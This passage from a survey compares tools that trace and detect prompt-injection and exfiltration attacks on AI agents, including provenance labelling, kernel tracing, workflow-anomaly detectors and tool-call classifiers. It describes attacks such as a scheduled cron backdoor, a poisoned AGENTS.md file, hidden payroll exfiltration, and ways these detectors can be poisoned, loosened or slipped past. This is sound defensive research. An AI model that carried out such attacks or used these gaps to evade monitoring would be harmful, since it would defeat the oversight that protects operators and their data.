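In the cron attack, the script's inode carries the label of the prompt that led the agent to write the script. When the scheduler opens and runs the script an hour later, the resulting processes and the connection to the attacker get the same label. Bao and colleagues ran this attack and recorded 165 log entries over five interactions with the model. Grouping the entries by label let them trace the connection back to the original request.

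In the other case, an agent wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for standing guidance about a project. The instruction was to answer a normal query by running a shell command that printed "hacked". Later, an independent session read the file, received an ordinary request and ran the command. AgentLoupe gives each new prompt its own label, which kept the victim's work separate from the attacker's. It also added a cross-reference from the new label to the old one, so the investigator could trace the command through the file to the session that had poisoned it. The record contained 126 entries.

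Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would fail in both cases, because the delay exceeds its time window and the later processes lie outside the original process tree. Their argument follows from AgentSight's published design, but they did not run the tool on either attack and list that comparison as future work.

A label can also spread too far. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built a similar tool that labels processes and files without reading any prompts, and they state its rule in Boolean algebra. Let τ be a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every process or file connected to the agent so far. An event such as a write is a matrix *C* with a single one, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. Then

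τ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ∨ (τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊗ *C*⁽ᵗ⁾),

where ∨ means "or" and ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition. The destination receives a mark if the source has one, and nothing in the formula ever removes a mark. Suppose an agent adds a line to a shared log, and a backup program reads the log. The backup program now has the mark, and so does every file it writes afterwards, and then every program that reads those files. Eventually the mark covers so much of the machine that it no longer helps an investigator.

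Researchers call this dependency explosion. AgentLoupe limits it with fresh labels for new prompts, rules that block older labels and labels from other sessions, and optional expiry times. Bao and colleagues say that the risk remains and that they have not measured how often the tool adds a wrong link or misses a real one. Their two attacks don't measure this, because they knew in advance which file carried the connection in each case. Measuring these errors would require many ordinary and hostile runs in which the researchers know the true source of every action.

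When a marked process ends, Agent-Warden also marks its parent, even if the parent never used the result. Cui and colleagues deliberately accepted the extra links this creates so that very short-lived helper processes would not break the chain. They tested the tool on a script that wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated monitoring program then read. A Langfuse trace of the same run did not connect the monitoring program to the agent because that program had no instrumentation. Agent-Warden found every expected link in all 30 runs with each combination of its two storage methods and two processor types. All these runs repeated one planned sequence, so they show that the tool is consistent but don't show that it would be accurate on unfamiliar activity.

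The tool does not record reads and writes through memory-mapped files, which a program treats as part of its own memory, or through `io_uring`, a Linux interface for submitting many operations at once. Its file labels exist only in memory, so a restart erases them. The tool would therefore miss an attacker whose scheduled job waits for the next restart.

### Making a link only when one process fits

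ExecWeave leaves a command unlinked if there is any visible doubt. For each command *s* that an agent's software reports, it collects the set *K*(*s*) of observed processes that could have carried it out. Wong and Chen define the link φ(*s*) as

φ(*s*) = *r* if *K*(*s*) = {*r*}, and φ(*s*) = ⊥ otherwise,

where *r* is a process and ⊥ stands for "unknown". The search begins when the software reports the command and lasts three seconds by default. It stops earlier if the tool call reports its result or the agent issues another command. A process fits if its program name, the start of its command line or its arguments match the command. ExecWeave gives each link a score between 0.80 and 0.95, but never uses the score to choose between two candidates. Every link also carries a note that it is an inference and does not prove cause.

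Wong and Chen tested the rule on artificial event streams with known answers. When two processes fitted a command, ExecWeave linked it to neither, while a version that always chose the process nearest in time made false links. But when they deleted the true process and left one other that also fitted, ExecWeave linked the command to the wrong process. The rule therefore protects against ambiguous records but not incomplete ones. A much simpler rule, based only on the program's path, performed just as well on these streams, so the test gives no reason to prefer ExecWeave's more elaborate matching.

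Incomplete records are common with ExecWeave's portable collector, which works on Linux, macOS and Windows. Instead of receiving an event for each new process, it takes a snapshot of the running processes at regular intervals. If snapshots come every Δ milliseconds and a process lives for *d* milliseconds, the chance that at least one snapshot includes it is

min(1, *d*/Δ),

provided that the snapshots are exactly on time. Wong and Chen measured the real rate by starting short-lived processes at random moments, 30 times for each setting. The table sets their results beside the rate from the formula.

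| Median duration of the process | Interval between snapshots | Rate from the formula | Processes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0 of 30 |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 72% | 17 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 30 of 30 |

Some of the differences arise because snapshots can be delayed and because the measured duration includes the time needed to start the process. Even at the shortest possible interval, 20 milliseconds, the collector missed 12 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. A command that copies one small file can finish even faster. If the collector misses the real copy command but catches another agent's two seconds later, ExecWeave can link the wrong process without indicating any uncertainty.

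The portable collector's file records are weaker still, because they show that a file changed during the session but not which process changed it. On Linux, ExecWeave can instead use `strace`, which follows a process and its descendants and records their system calls directly. This identifies the process behind each supported file or network operation.

A correct link to a process may not identify the agent. When Wong and Chen ran a group chat in the AutoGen framework with a small local model, ExecWeave linked three agents to the same process, the one running AutoGen. If that process had read a sensitive file, the operating system's record could not have shown which of the three agents was responsible.

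### The cost of recording

Each team measured how much its tool slowed down a computer, but on different work.

| Tool | Task | Time without the tool | Time with it | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| AgentSight | Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| AgentSight | Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |
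| AgentLoupe | Understanding a code repository | 167.14 s | 174.65 s | 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | Writing code | 100.40 s | 108.40 s | 8.0% |
| AgentLoupe | Compiling source code | 23.00 s | 24.78 s | 7.7% |
| ExecWeave, portable collector | Short file and process workload | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| ExecWeave, portable collector | Medium workload | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
| ExecWeave, portable collector | Long workload | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

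AgentSight's three results average 2.9 percent. Bao and colleagues measured AgentSight on their own three tasks and got the same average, from results of 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 percent. These differences are small and come from few runs, three for each task in the AgentSight test and five in the AgentLoupe test. With its labels switched off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compilation 0.1 percent faster than with no tool, which can only be chance variation.

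The ExecWeave figures, which are medians from 10 to 30 pairs of runs, leave little doubt that the collector adds substantial overhead, but they do not allow a fair ranking. An agent spends much of its time waiting for a model to answer, which hides the overhead of recording. Wong and Chen's workloads consist of file operations and new processes, without such pauses. The measured time also includes starting and stopping the collector, which takes up most of a run lasting less than a tenth of a second.

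Agent-Warden offers a better comparison because Cui and colleagues also used a dense workload without a model, which consisted of 1,000 rounds of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files. Agent-Warden added between 0.2 and 3.5 percent overhead. Recording such events inside the kernel evidently doesn't have to add much overhead, although Agent-Warden covers fewer kinds of event than ExecWeave and captures no network activity.

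### Whether the second record improves detection

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested the value of the extra record on 4,047 sessions, far more than the handful of cases used to evaluate AgentSight and AgentLoupe. They avoided the matching problem by running each session in its own container, an isolated environment with its own set of processes, and attaching a separate `strace` to each, so every system call in a container's log belongs to that session. In a check of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events came from another session. This method can match an event to a session but not to a single tool call. It also does not suit agents that share a machine without containers, services already running when the tracer started, or agents built into desktop applications.

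The researchers then trained or prompted ten detectors to find attacks using the application's record (the list of tools, the prompt and the transcript), the system calls, or both. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Which record worked better depended on the attack. When a tool secretly copied credentials into a log, neither the reading nor the copying appeared in the transcript, and the ten detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.586 with the application's record and 0.976 with the system calls. For attacks that planted misleading references in material the agent retrieved, the application's record worked better, with an AUROC of 0.906 compared with 0.703 for the system calls, because the whole effect of the attack was in the text.

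All ten detectors did best with both records on familiar kinds of attack, and seven of the ten did so on families of attack left out of training. King and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves and used one agent program for the main collection, so the exact scores may not hold for a company's own agents. The results still support keeping both records, as does the supplier report, where the system calls alone would help little. The data agent connects to the same database server, and the delivery agent to the same mail server, in both the harmless and the attacked run. The payroll query and the outside address are in the contents of those connections.

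### Work on other machines

All these tools monitor only the computer on which they run. If an agent uses a hosted model, a local probe can copy the request and the reply, but Wong and Chen point out that it cannot show the processes on the provider's side. Similarly, when an agent calls a tool on a remote MCP server, local evidence can establish that the client made the call and that data crossed the network, but not what the tool did next.

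In the supplier report, a kernel probe could observe the altered conversion program only if `generate_pdf` ran on one of the company's own machines. If an outside vendor ran it, the company's record would show only the document going to the vendor, as in every harmless run, because the second transfer would leave from the vendor's server. The vendor could send spans that join the company's trace, but these would contain only what the vendor's software reported. If a provider runs the agent as well as the model, the customer cannot attach a kernel probe and depends entirely on the records the provider chooses to export.

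## Comparing a run with the workflows seen before

The simplest way to search traces for an attack is to write down a sequence that should never occur and look for it. Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules* describes a language for such rules, in which `A -> B` matches if B comes at any point after A, and `A ~> B` matches only if B comes directly after A. For the supplier report, a security team could forbid a sensitive read followed by a send to an outside address. As a condition on spans, the rule would flag any trace that contains two spans *x* and *y* such that

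- *x* is an `execute_tool query_database` span, and its table is on a list of sensitive tables;
- *y* is an `execute_tool email_report` span, and its recipient's address does not belong to the company;
- *x* ends before *y* starts.

The attacked run meets all three conditions, because span F reads the payroll table and ends at second 12, and span J starts emailing the outside address at second 14. The harmless run meets only the last condition. Anyone who receives the alarm can see which two calls caused it, and the security team can edit the rule without changing the agents' code.

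However, a rule covers only the tools, tables and addresses that its author thought of. One of Invariant Labs' example rules matches a message containing a secret key followed by a call to `create_pr` or `add_comment`, so it would miss an agent that published the key with another tool. A mistake in a readable rule can also be easy to miss. Invariant Labs gives a rule for agents that read an inbox and then email an unknown address, which it identifies with the pattern `.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*`. Square brackets match a single character, so the pattern excludes every domain whose first letter occurs in "ourcompany.com", such as `partner.example`, rather than only the company's own domain.

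The order of two calls is also weak evidence that data moved from one to the other. In an example from *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), an employee asks an agent to redact a confidential file, combine it with a second file and send the result to an outside vendor. A rule based on order alone would raise an alarm, although the agent did what the employee asked. The paper's method follows the data through each command and accounts for how often the redaction tool has failed.

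Every agent also needs its own rules, so Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, prefer to learn the limits of normal behaviour from past runs. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, traces this idea to 1996, when Forrest and colleagues described the normal behaviour of Unix programs by short sequences of system calls and treated departures from them as signs of an attack.

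### How TraceAegis learns a workflow

Liu and colleagues' system, TraceAegis, learns from runs that its operators believe to be harmless. A gateway between the agent and its tools records the order of the calls and each call's name, arguments and result. TraceAegis does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a company often cannot obtain.

TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels, with level 1 at the top. The clinic agent calls `GetSymptomKeywords`, then `RecommendOffices`, and then the checklist tools of one or more of 18 departments. Each tool starts on the level of its earliest position in any training run. If one run calls orthopaedics third and psychiatry fourth, and another calls them in the opposite order, both start on level 3 and TraceAegis ignores their order. It then adjusts the levels until, from each call to the next in every run, the level stays the same or rises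 by one.

Next, TraceAegis cuts each run into execution units, which are short paths with one tool from each level. A run that visits both departments becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. A language model then lists the conditions that led to each unit's final action, such as "knee pain" for orthopaedics. It merges the conditions of all units that use the same tools in the same order, so "knee pain" and "arm pain" become alternative reasons for the same referral.

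A new run *P* is normal only if it passes two tests:

Normal(*P*) = Struc(*P*) ∧ Sem(*P*),

where ∧ means "and". Struc(*P*) is true if every unit of the run occurred in training. If it is, a language model decides Sem(*P*) by comparing the contents of each unit with the learned conditions. The clinic runs below show the possible outcomes.

| Patient's complaint | Order of calls | Structure | Meaning |
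|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle pain and psychological discomfort | Keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics, psychiatry | Passes | Passes |
| Ankle pain | Orthopaedics, keywords, recommendation | Fails | Not tested |
| Foot pain | Keywords, recommendation, ear, nose and throat | Passes | Fails |

The foot-pain run fails because the conditions for its path come from earlier ear, nose and throat patients, whose symptoms were nothing like foot pain.

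### Benchmark results and false alarms

Liu and colleagues tested the system on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits procurement requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs use an unfamiliar sequence of tools, and the other half use a familiar sequence with the wrong contents, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain.

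They report the F1 score, which combines precision *p* (the share of flagged runs that were abnormal) and recall *r* (the share of abnormal runs that the detector flagged):

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

A detector scores close to 1 only if both are high. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis scored 0.965 on the clinic runs and 0.932 on the procurement runs, although the paper's introduction gives 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for procurement. The table compares three of the five models, each working alone and as part of TraceAegis. The false alarm counts shown here are approximate because the paper doesn't report them. They are inferred from its precision, recall and accuracy figures, which imply a test set with 300 harmless runs.

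| Model and scenario | F1, model alone | F1, TraceAegis | False alarms, model alone | False alarms, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 0.850 | 0.965 | 15 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3, procurement | 0.842 | 0.932 | 12 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, clinic | 0.865 | 0.948 | 6 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, procurement | 0.648 | 0.936 | 7 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-27B, clinic | 0.666 | 0.814 | 157 | 108 |
| Gemma-3-27B, procurement | 0.512 | 0.739 | 2 | 65 |

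TraceAegis raised the F1 score in every row, mostly by finding more of the abnormal runs. In four of the six rows, it also flagged more harmless runs than the model did alone. Its best result was 10 false alarms in 300 runs, a false positive rate of about 3 percent. With Gemma, the smallest of these models, it flagged more than a third of the harmless clinic runs.

The choice of model affected the structural test less than the check on contents. In the procurement scenario, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with unfamiliar sequences, whichever model it used. Of the 150 runs with familiar sequences but wrong contents, it caught 130 with DeepSeek-V3 and only 64 with Gemma.

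Liu and colleagues also removed each main component in turn. On the clinic runs with DeepSeek-V3, the F1 score fell from 0.965 to 0.756 without the levels and to 0.908 without the learned conditions. Removing the levels lowered the score more because the conditions depend on them. Without separate units, the model mixed gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology visits into a single rule that left out the oncology visit.

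A further test used a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, which works through five stages ending in a runtime check and a report. The company's red team, employees who act as attackers, hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would retrieve. In one attack, the instructions made the agent write its report before the runtime check. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 crafted runs of this general kind, or 94.3 percent. Liu and colleagues call this accuracy, but it is recall, and they do not say how many ordinary runs the system flagged. The agent's nearly fixed sequence of five stages is also easy to learn.

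TraceAegis did less well in an outside comparison. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports its recall on three public collections of unsafe or failed runs as 96.4, 94.5 and 34.6 percent. Across all three, TraceAegis found 58.4 percent of the abnormal runs and flagged 3.38 percent of the harmless ones. The paper's own detector found 89.4 percent and flagged 0.89 percent.

That comparison has weaknesses too. The harmless runs came from simulated household, science and shopping tasks, while most of the abnormal runs came from other sources, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the source. Zhang and colleagues also removed the text from the inputs of graph-based detectors. If they also did this for TraceAegis, its test of meaning had little text to assess.

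Their detector, Skynet, turns each run into a graph of steps and dependencies, and the graph into a vector *z*. It compares the vector with the centres *c*₁, …, *c*₁₅₀ of 150 groups of harmless runs, and its score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

*S* = minₖ ‖*z* − *c*ₖ‖².

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 centres with one, recall fell by about a third. Normal runs evidently form many distinct groups that a single average describes poorly. Even with 150 centres, Skynet was weaker on indirect prompt injections, because those runs most closely resembled harmless ones.

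### Applying the tests to the supplier report

The harmless and attacked runs of the supplier report share one execution unit (`query_database`, `generate_pdf`, `email_report`), so only the test of meaning can catch the attack. If all past runs read the supplier table and emailed the manager, the attacked run breaks both conditions by reading the payroll table and emailing the outside address, and TraceAegis should raise an alarm.

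The result is less certain if the personnel director's salary reports are also among the training runs. In the clinic, each department has its own tool, so TraceAegis learns separate conditions for each department. Both kinds of report, however, use the same three tools, so their conditions go into the same rule. The merged rule could allow either the supplier or the payroll table, and either a company address or the accountants' address, without recording which table went with which address. A payroll report sent to a manager with no right to see it would then meet every condition. If salary reports are rare, TraceAegis could instead raise an alarm at the next report to the accountants, because Liu and colleagues' prompt instructs the model to discard outliers when it merges conditions.

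The matching is also lenient. Under the rules in the prompt, a group of conditions is met if at least one item resembles an expected one, and the model should accept extra items. This avoids an alarm when one patient reports "chest discomfort" and earlier ones reported "chest pain". But an attacker who had the data agent read the supplier and payroll tables in one query could pass that part of the test because the supplier table was expected.

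Agent-Sentry deals with the outside address more directly. For each argument of a tool call, it records whether the value came from the user's prompt, a trusted source or an untrusted one. It then compares this pattern with earlier legitimate runs and leaves unclear cases to a language model. On two public benchmarks it blocked 94.3 percent of successful injections and allowed 95.1 percent of harmless runs. In principle it could distinguish the personnel director, who typed the accountants' address, from the attacker, who hid an address in a document. This is harder in practice because the agent itself reports where each value came from, and an attacker may have misled it. Agent-Sentry also treats the whole user prompt as trusted, so the coordinator's software would have to record the manager's attachment as outside material.

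### When normal behaviour changes

A single bad training run can permanently weaken TraceAegis's check on the order of tool calls. In its published pseudocode, a tool's level can move towards the top but never back down. Suppose one clinic training run in a thousand calls orthopaedics first, which moves orthopaedics to level 1. In the other runs, the keyword and recommendation tools come before orthopaedics. Level numbers may not fall from one call to the next within a run, so those two tools move to level 1 as well. TraceAegis then accepts the three tools in any order. A later run that goes to orthopaedics before looking up any symptoms will pass the structural test, and no number of correct runs will restore the old order. The bad run has also erased the order of the keyword and recommendation tools, although Liu and colleagues state that new data cannot invalidate relations already found.

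Praetor, the system in Dang's paper, learns which tool calls may follow each sequence of three calls and blocks any other call. It discards any three-call sequence with fewer than three observed next calls, so that one stray run cannot make it allow a new sequence, but this also removes rare legitimate sequences. In a test on 100 harmless runs, Praetor wrongly blocked 12 calls, about two thirds of them in uncommon sequences, and two tasks failed as a result. With ten times as many training runs, the share of harmless tasks that failed dropped from 2.0 to 0.2 percent.

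Dang assumes that the training runs are free of attacks, and recommends generating them in an isolated environment with prepared prompts because a patient attacker could contaminate records from live use. However, prepared prompts may not include the odd requests that real users make.

Learned workflows also have to be stable enough to learn. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks and repeated each task ten times with identical instructions. For two runs with tool sequences *s* and *s*′, Yagubyan measured similarity as

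1 − *d*(*s*, *s*′) / max(|*s*|, |*s*′|),

where *d* is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and |*s*| is the length of *s*. The average was 0.87. Agreement between the arguments was lower, at 0.69, and on deliberately vague tasks it was only 0.52. Depending on the model, the ten runs of a task produced between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences on average. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents. The tools were simulations that always gave the same answer to the same call, which real tools do not.

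Differences in arguments were not significantly linked to whether a task succeeded. Most were harmless, such as a reworded search or a different date format. A detector that flags every unfamiliar argument would therefore produce many false alarms, but one that ignores arguments cannot detect the attack on the supplier report.

Open-ended work is harder still. Dang's attacks succeeded 2.2 percent of the time against three agents with structured tasks, 8.6 percent against a travel planner and 12.6 percent against a research agent. Remembering more preceding calls does not solve the problem. In a set of attacks that began with normal steps, 45 percent succeeded with a memory of two calls and none with a memory of three. A memory of five could not improve on that, and 7.1 percent of harmless tasks failed because many legitimate sequences had become too rare to keep.

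If the data agent starts checking exchange rates before it queries the supplier table, TraceAegis will flag the run because no training run contains that unit. The same happens when a developer gives the agent a new tool. An operator can add the new runs to the training set, but each addition may permanently loosen the levels. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) also objects that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for every scenario, so a company with many kinds of task must maintain many sets of templates.

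Dang measured the effect of such changes by replacing a fifth of an agent's tools. The share of harmless tasks that failed rose from 2.0 to 24.0 percent, then fell to 3.8 percent after people had approved 350 of the blocked sequences and Praetor had learned them. Dang estimates the approval work at 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence. Ninety seconds may be enough to recognise a renamed tool, but deciding whether a payroll report should go to a new outside address could mean asking the person who requested it.

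A tool can also change while keeping its name. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to a set of MCP tools over 77 days and counted seven that had drifted, after excluding three others. A structural test would miss all seven changes because the agent still calls the same tools in the same order. ProbeID's rule, which compares a tool's current answers with those recorded when the tool was admitted, rejected three of the seven changes. For three of the four it accepted, it had only one recorded call, so the margin of error was too wide for any change to exceed.

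## Classifying runs by the text of their tool calls

TraceAegis has to learn separate conditions for each kind of task. A company could instead train one classifier on runs that people have labelled as attacked or harmless. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Sultan Zavrak tests this approach on MCP tool calls. The classifier uses each call's tool name, arguments and result, but not the user's request or the agent's reasoning. It works on finished runs, so it can help an investigator but can't stop an agent from sending an email.

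### From tool calls to a graph

Zavrak represents each run as a graph with one node per tool call. A sequential edge joins each call to the next. A data-flow edge joins two calls if the later one seems to reuse the earlier one's result, which would make the edge a rough substitute for a span link. Zavrak infers reuse if the later call's arguments contain either the first 50 characters of the result or any of its first five words that has more than four characters. Results longer than 1,000 characters produce no data-flow edges, because long texts cause too many accidental matches.

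The supplier report becomes a graph with three nodes: `query_database`, `generate_pdf` and `email_report`. If `generate_pdf` returns a file name and `email_report` attaches that file, a data-flow edge joins them. A table of suppliers or salaries would probably exceed 1,000 characters, so no data-flow edge would join the query to the PDF, even though the payroll data passed from one to the other. The harmless and attacked runs would then have identical graphs. Every edge also works in both directions, so the graph does not show which call came first.

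### From text to numbers

Zavrak compares two ways of representing each node as numbers. The first uses only metadata: the tool's name, the length of the result and a hash of the arguments. A hash is a number computed from a text. Identical texts always produce the same hash, but even a small change normally produces an unrelated one, so a hash can help a classifier recognise arguments it has seen before but not similar ones.

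The second description uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a request to read the supplier table should have an embedding close to that of a request to list all suppliers. Zavrak's embedding model produces 384 numbers for a call's arguments and 384 for its result. It processes only the first 512 characters of each text.

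Runs contain different numbers of calls, but most classifiers need an input of fixed length. Pooling provides one. If *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are the embeddings of a run's *n* calls, the pooled description is

*z* = (mean(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)),

where the mean and the maximum are taken separately at each of the 768 positions. The result always has 1,536 numbers. Pooling also dilutes small changes. If an attacker alters one call and its embedding changes by δ, the mean changes by only δ/*n*. The maximum preserves an unusual value only if no other call has a higher one at that position.

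Several of the classifiers work directly on these pooled numbers. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) compute a weighted sum of them. The decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual numbers. The random forest combines the predictions of 200 trees, while XGBoost builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network.

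A graph neural network makes use of the edges before pooling. In each round, it updates the description *h*ᵢ of call *i* to

*h*ᵢ′ = *f*(*h*ᵢ, {*h*ⱼ : *j* ∈ *N*(*i*)}),

where *N*(*i*) is the set of calls joined to call *i*, and *f* is a function learned in training. After two rounds, the number used in the study, each description can reflect calls up to two edges away. Zavrak tried three designs, called GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, which combine the neighbours' descriptions in different ways.

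### Results on unfamiliar tasks

The main test used *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), a benchmark built from 80 tasks, such as checking a calendar or searching a database. Its 3,802 attacks replace a tool's arguments, its result or both. Zavrak used the 3,797 attacked runs and 605 harmless runs that contained tool calls. To test the classifiers on unfamiliar tasks, Zavrak assigned 70 percent of the tasks to training, 10 percent to validation and the remaining 20 percent to testing.

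GraphSAGE reached an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata alone and 0.917 with text. The table shows how all the classifiers performed with text, averaged over three random splits of the tasks.

| Classifier | Uses the graph | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Yes | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
| GCN | Yes | 0.902 | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
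| MLP | No | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Linear SVM | No | 0.891 | 77.7% | 18.0% |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | No | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | No | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

XGBoost and the random forest have almost the same AUROC, but at the standard threshold the random forest flagged more than twice as many harmless runs. Even XGBoost's false positive rate of 7.1 percent would make most alarms false in daily use if attacks are rare. That rate is also imprecise, because each test included only about 120 harmless runs, a fifth of the total, and XGBoost flagged about nine of them. The rate's standard deviation across the three divisions of the data was 3.1 percentage points.

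The graph added little because the attacks in RAS-Eval change what the calls contain but rarely change how they connect. Logistic regression, which ignores the edges, matched the best graph network. Many tasks also need only a few tools, so there are few connections to learn from. Edges might be more useful for attacks that spread over many calls or agents, but the RAS-Eval results aren't enough to tell.

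Metadata can capture a real feature of an attack and still not distinguish the attack from harmless activity. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a random forest that used 19 features of tool-call logs, but not their contents, to find agents whose memory an attacker had poisoned. Harmless runs in which an agent sent a message based on its memory always showed the same pattern as the attacks. Similarly, a database query followed by an email is common in harmless runs.

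Training such a classifier requires examples of attacks. A GAT trained on text reached an AUROC of 0.800 with a tenth of the labels and 0.944 with all of them. Companies usually have far more harmless runs than known attacks, so Zavrak also tried training the GAT on unlabelled harmless runs first. This lowered the AUROC to 0.686 with a tenth of the labels and did not improve it with all of them.

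### Memorised tasks

Results look much better if runs of the same task appear in both training and testing. When Zavrak split the runs at random instead of by task, GAT's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 with metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 with text, because the classifier had learned to recognise tasks by the tools they used.

The way Fu and colleagues generated the attacks helps explain why recognising a task was so useful. For a task with *n* tools, they could alter any combination of the *n* inputs and *n* outputs, giving up to

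2²ⁿ − 1

attacks. That is 3 attacks for a task with one tool, 15 with two and 63 with three. Each task has at most about eight harmless runs, one for each model. A classifier could therefore do well by guessing "harmless" for a task with one tool and "attacked" for a task with three, without detecting any attack.

Studies of classifiers that examine single prompts have found similar effects. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), accuracy was 100 percent with a random split and 75.5 percent when the test set consisted mostly of three attack types left out of training. In the random split, 70.1 percent of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) left out one dataset at a time from a collection of 18 and found that standard cross-validation had overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, depending on which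 language model's internal states the classifiers used.

### Other clues in the data

The training and test sets contain different tasks, but they can share attack texts because Fu and colleagues wrote 58 attack templates for 29 tools and reused them across tasks. For example, a training task and a test task that both use the calendar tool can contain the same planted text. XGBoost's AUROC of 0.975 therefore shows that it can find familiar attacks in unfamiliar tasks, which is easier than finding new attacks.

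*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a detector's results can depend on familiar material. It re-tested fifteen released detectors that screen individual texts for injected instructions, setting each to flag 1 percent of harmless texts. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1 percent of injections in a benchmark of emails, tables and code answers, but only 2.1 percent in tool results from simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Its training data included full examples made in the same way as the first benchmark. The training data also included many of the attacks in a third benchmark, but only as short prompts. When that benchmark placed attacks inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1 percent of the ones in its training data and 55.8 percent of the others. RAS-Eval is an easier test for a classifier because both the planted text and the form of the tool calls are familiar.

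A classifier may also be partly recognising which language model produced a run. All the attacked runs came from GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless runs came from eight models. The model writes the arguments of each call, so the text could reveal its habits, such as how it words a search. Zavrak checked whether metadata could identify GLM-4-Flash among the harmless runs and got an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing. The check did not cover text, on which all the best results depend. Comparing attacked and harmless runs from GLM-4-Flash alone would show whether the classifier can detect attacks without this clue, but RAS-Eval has too few harmless runs from that model.

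King and colleagues found a clear case of a detector relying on the agent's software. They trained detectors on runs of Claude Code and tested them on 592 runs of a different agent with a different model. One detector, TabPFN, had an AUROC of 0.874 on unfamiliar families of attack with Claude Code, but only 0.662 with the new agent. The researchers traced the drop to a count of files in Linux's temporary folder, where Claude Code always put files and the other agent often didn't. XGBoost did better in the same test, with an AUROC of 0.842.

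As in the Skynet comparison, a classifier can learn to recognise where runs came from. In Zavrak's study, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.986 on a combined collection in which one source supplied only harmless runs. Zavrak does not treat the high scores on that collection as evidence that combining sources improves detection. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) tested another detector on RAS-Eval's attacks but took its harmless test runs from two other collections, so its results on those attacks have the same weakness.

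Attacked runs make up 86 percent of RAS-Eval's data, which also inflates some measures. A program that flagged every run would have an F1 score of about 0.93, so XGBoost's 0.958 is only a small improvement. AUROC, recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the proportion of attacked runs, so they are better measures here.

### Attacks that change little text

The attacks that Zavrak's classifiers found most easily were also the most common. The table shows GraphSAGE's recall for each kind of attack in one of the three tests.

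| What the attacker changed | Attacked runs | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and results | 527 | 86.9% |
| Results only | 77 | 81.8% |
| Arguments only | 57 | 36.8% |

The network found 21 of the 57 attacks that changed only the arguments. Replacing one file path or document number with another barely changes the embedding, even if the new file is secret. Zavrak did not report this breakdown for XGBoost, which may have done better.

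Zavrak describes attacks that alter both arguments and results as the most common in practice, but their share of RAS-Eval mostly reflects how Fu and colleagues built it. With three tools, there are 63 possible combinations of altered arguments and results, and 49 of them include at least one of each. If attacks on arguments only, results only, and both were equally common, GraphSAGE's overall recall in this test would fall from about 82 to 68.5 percent.

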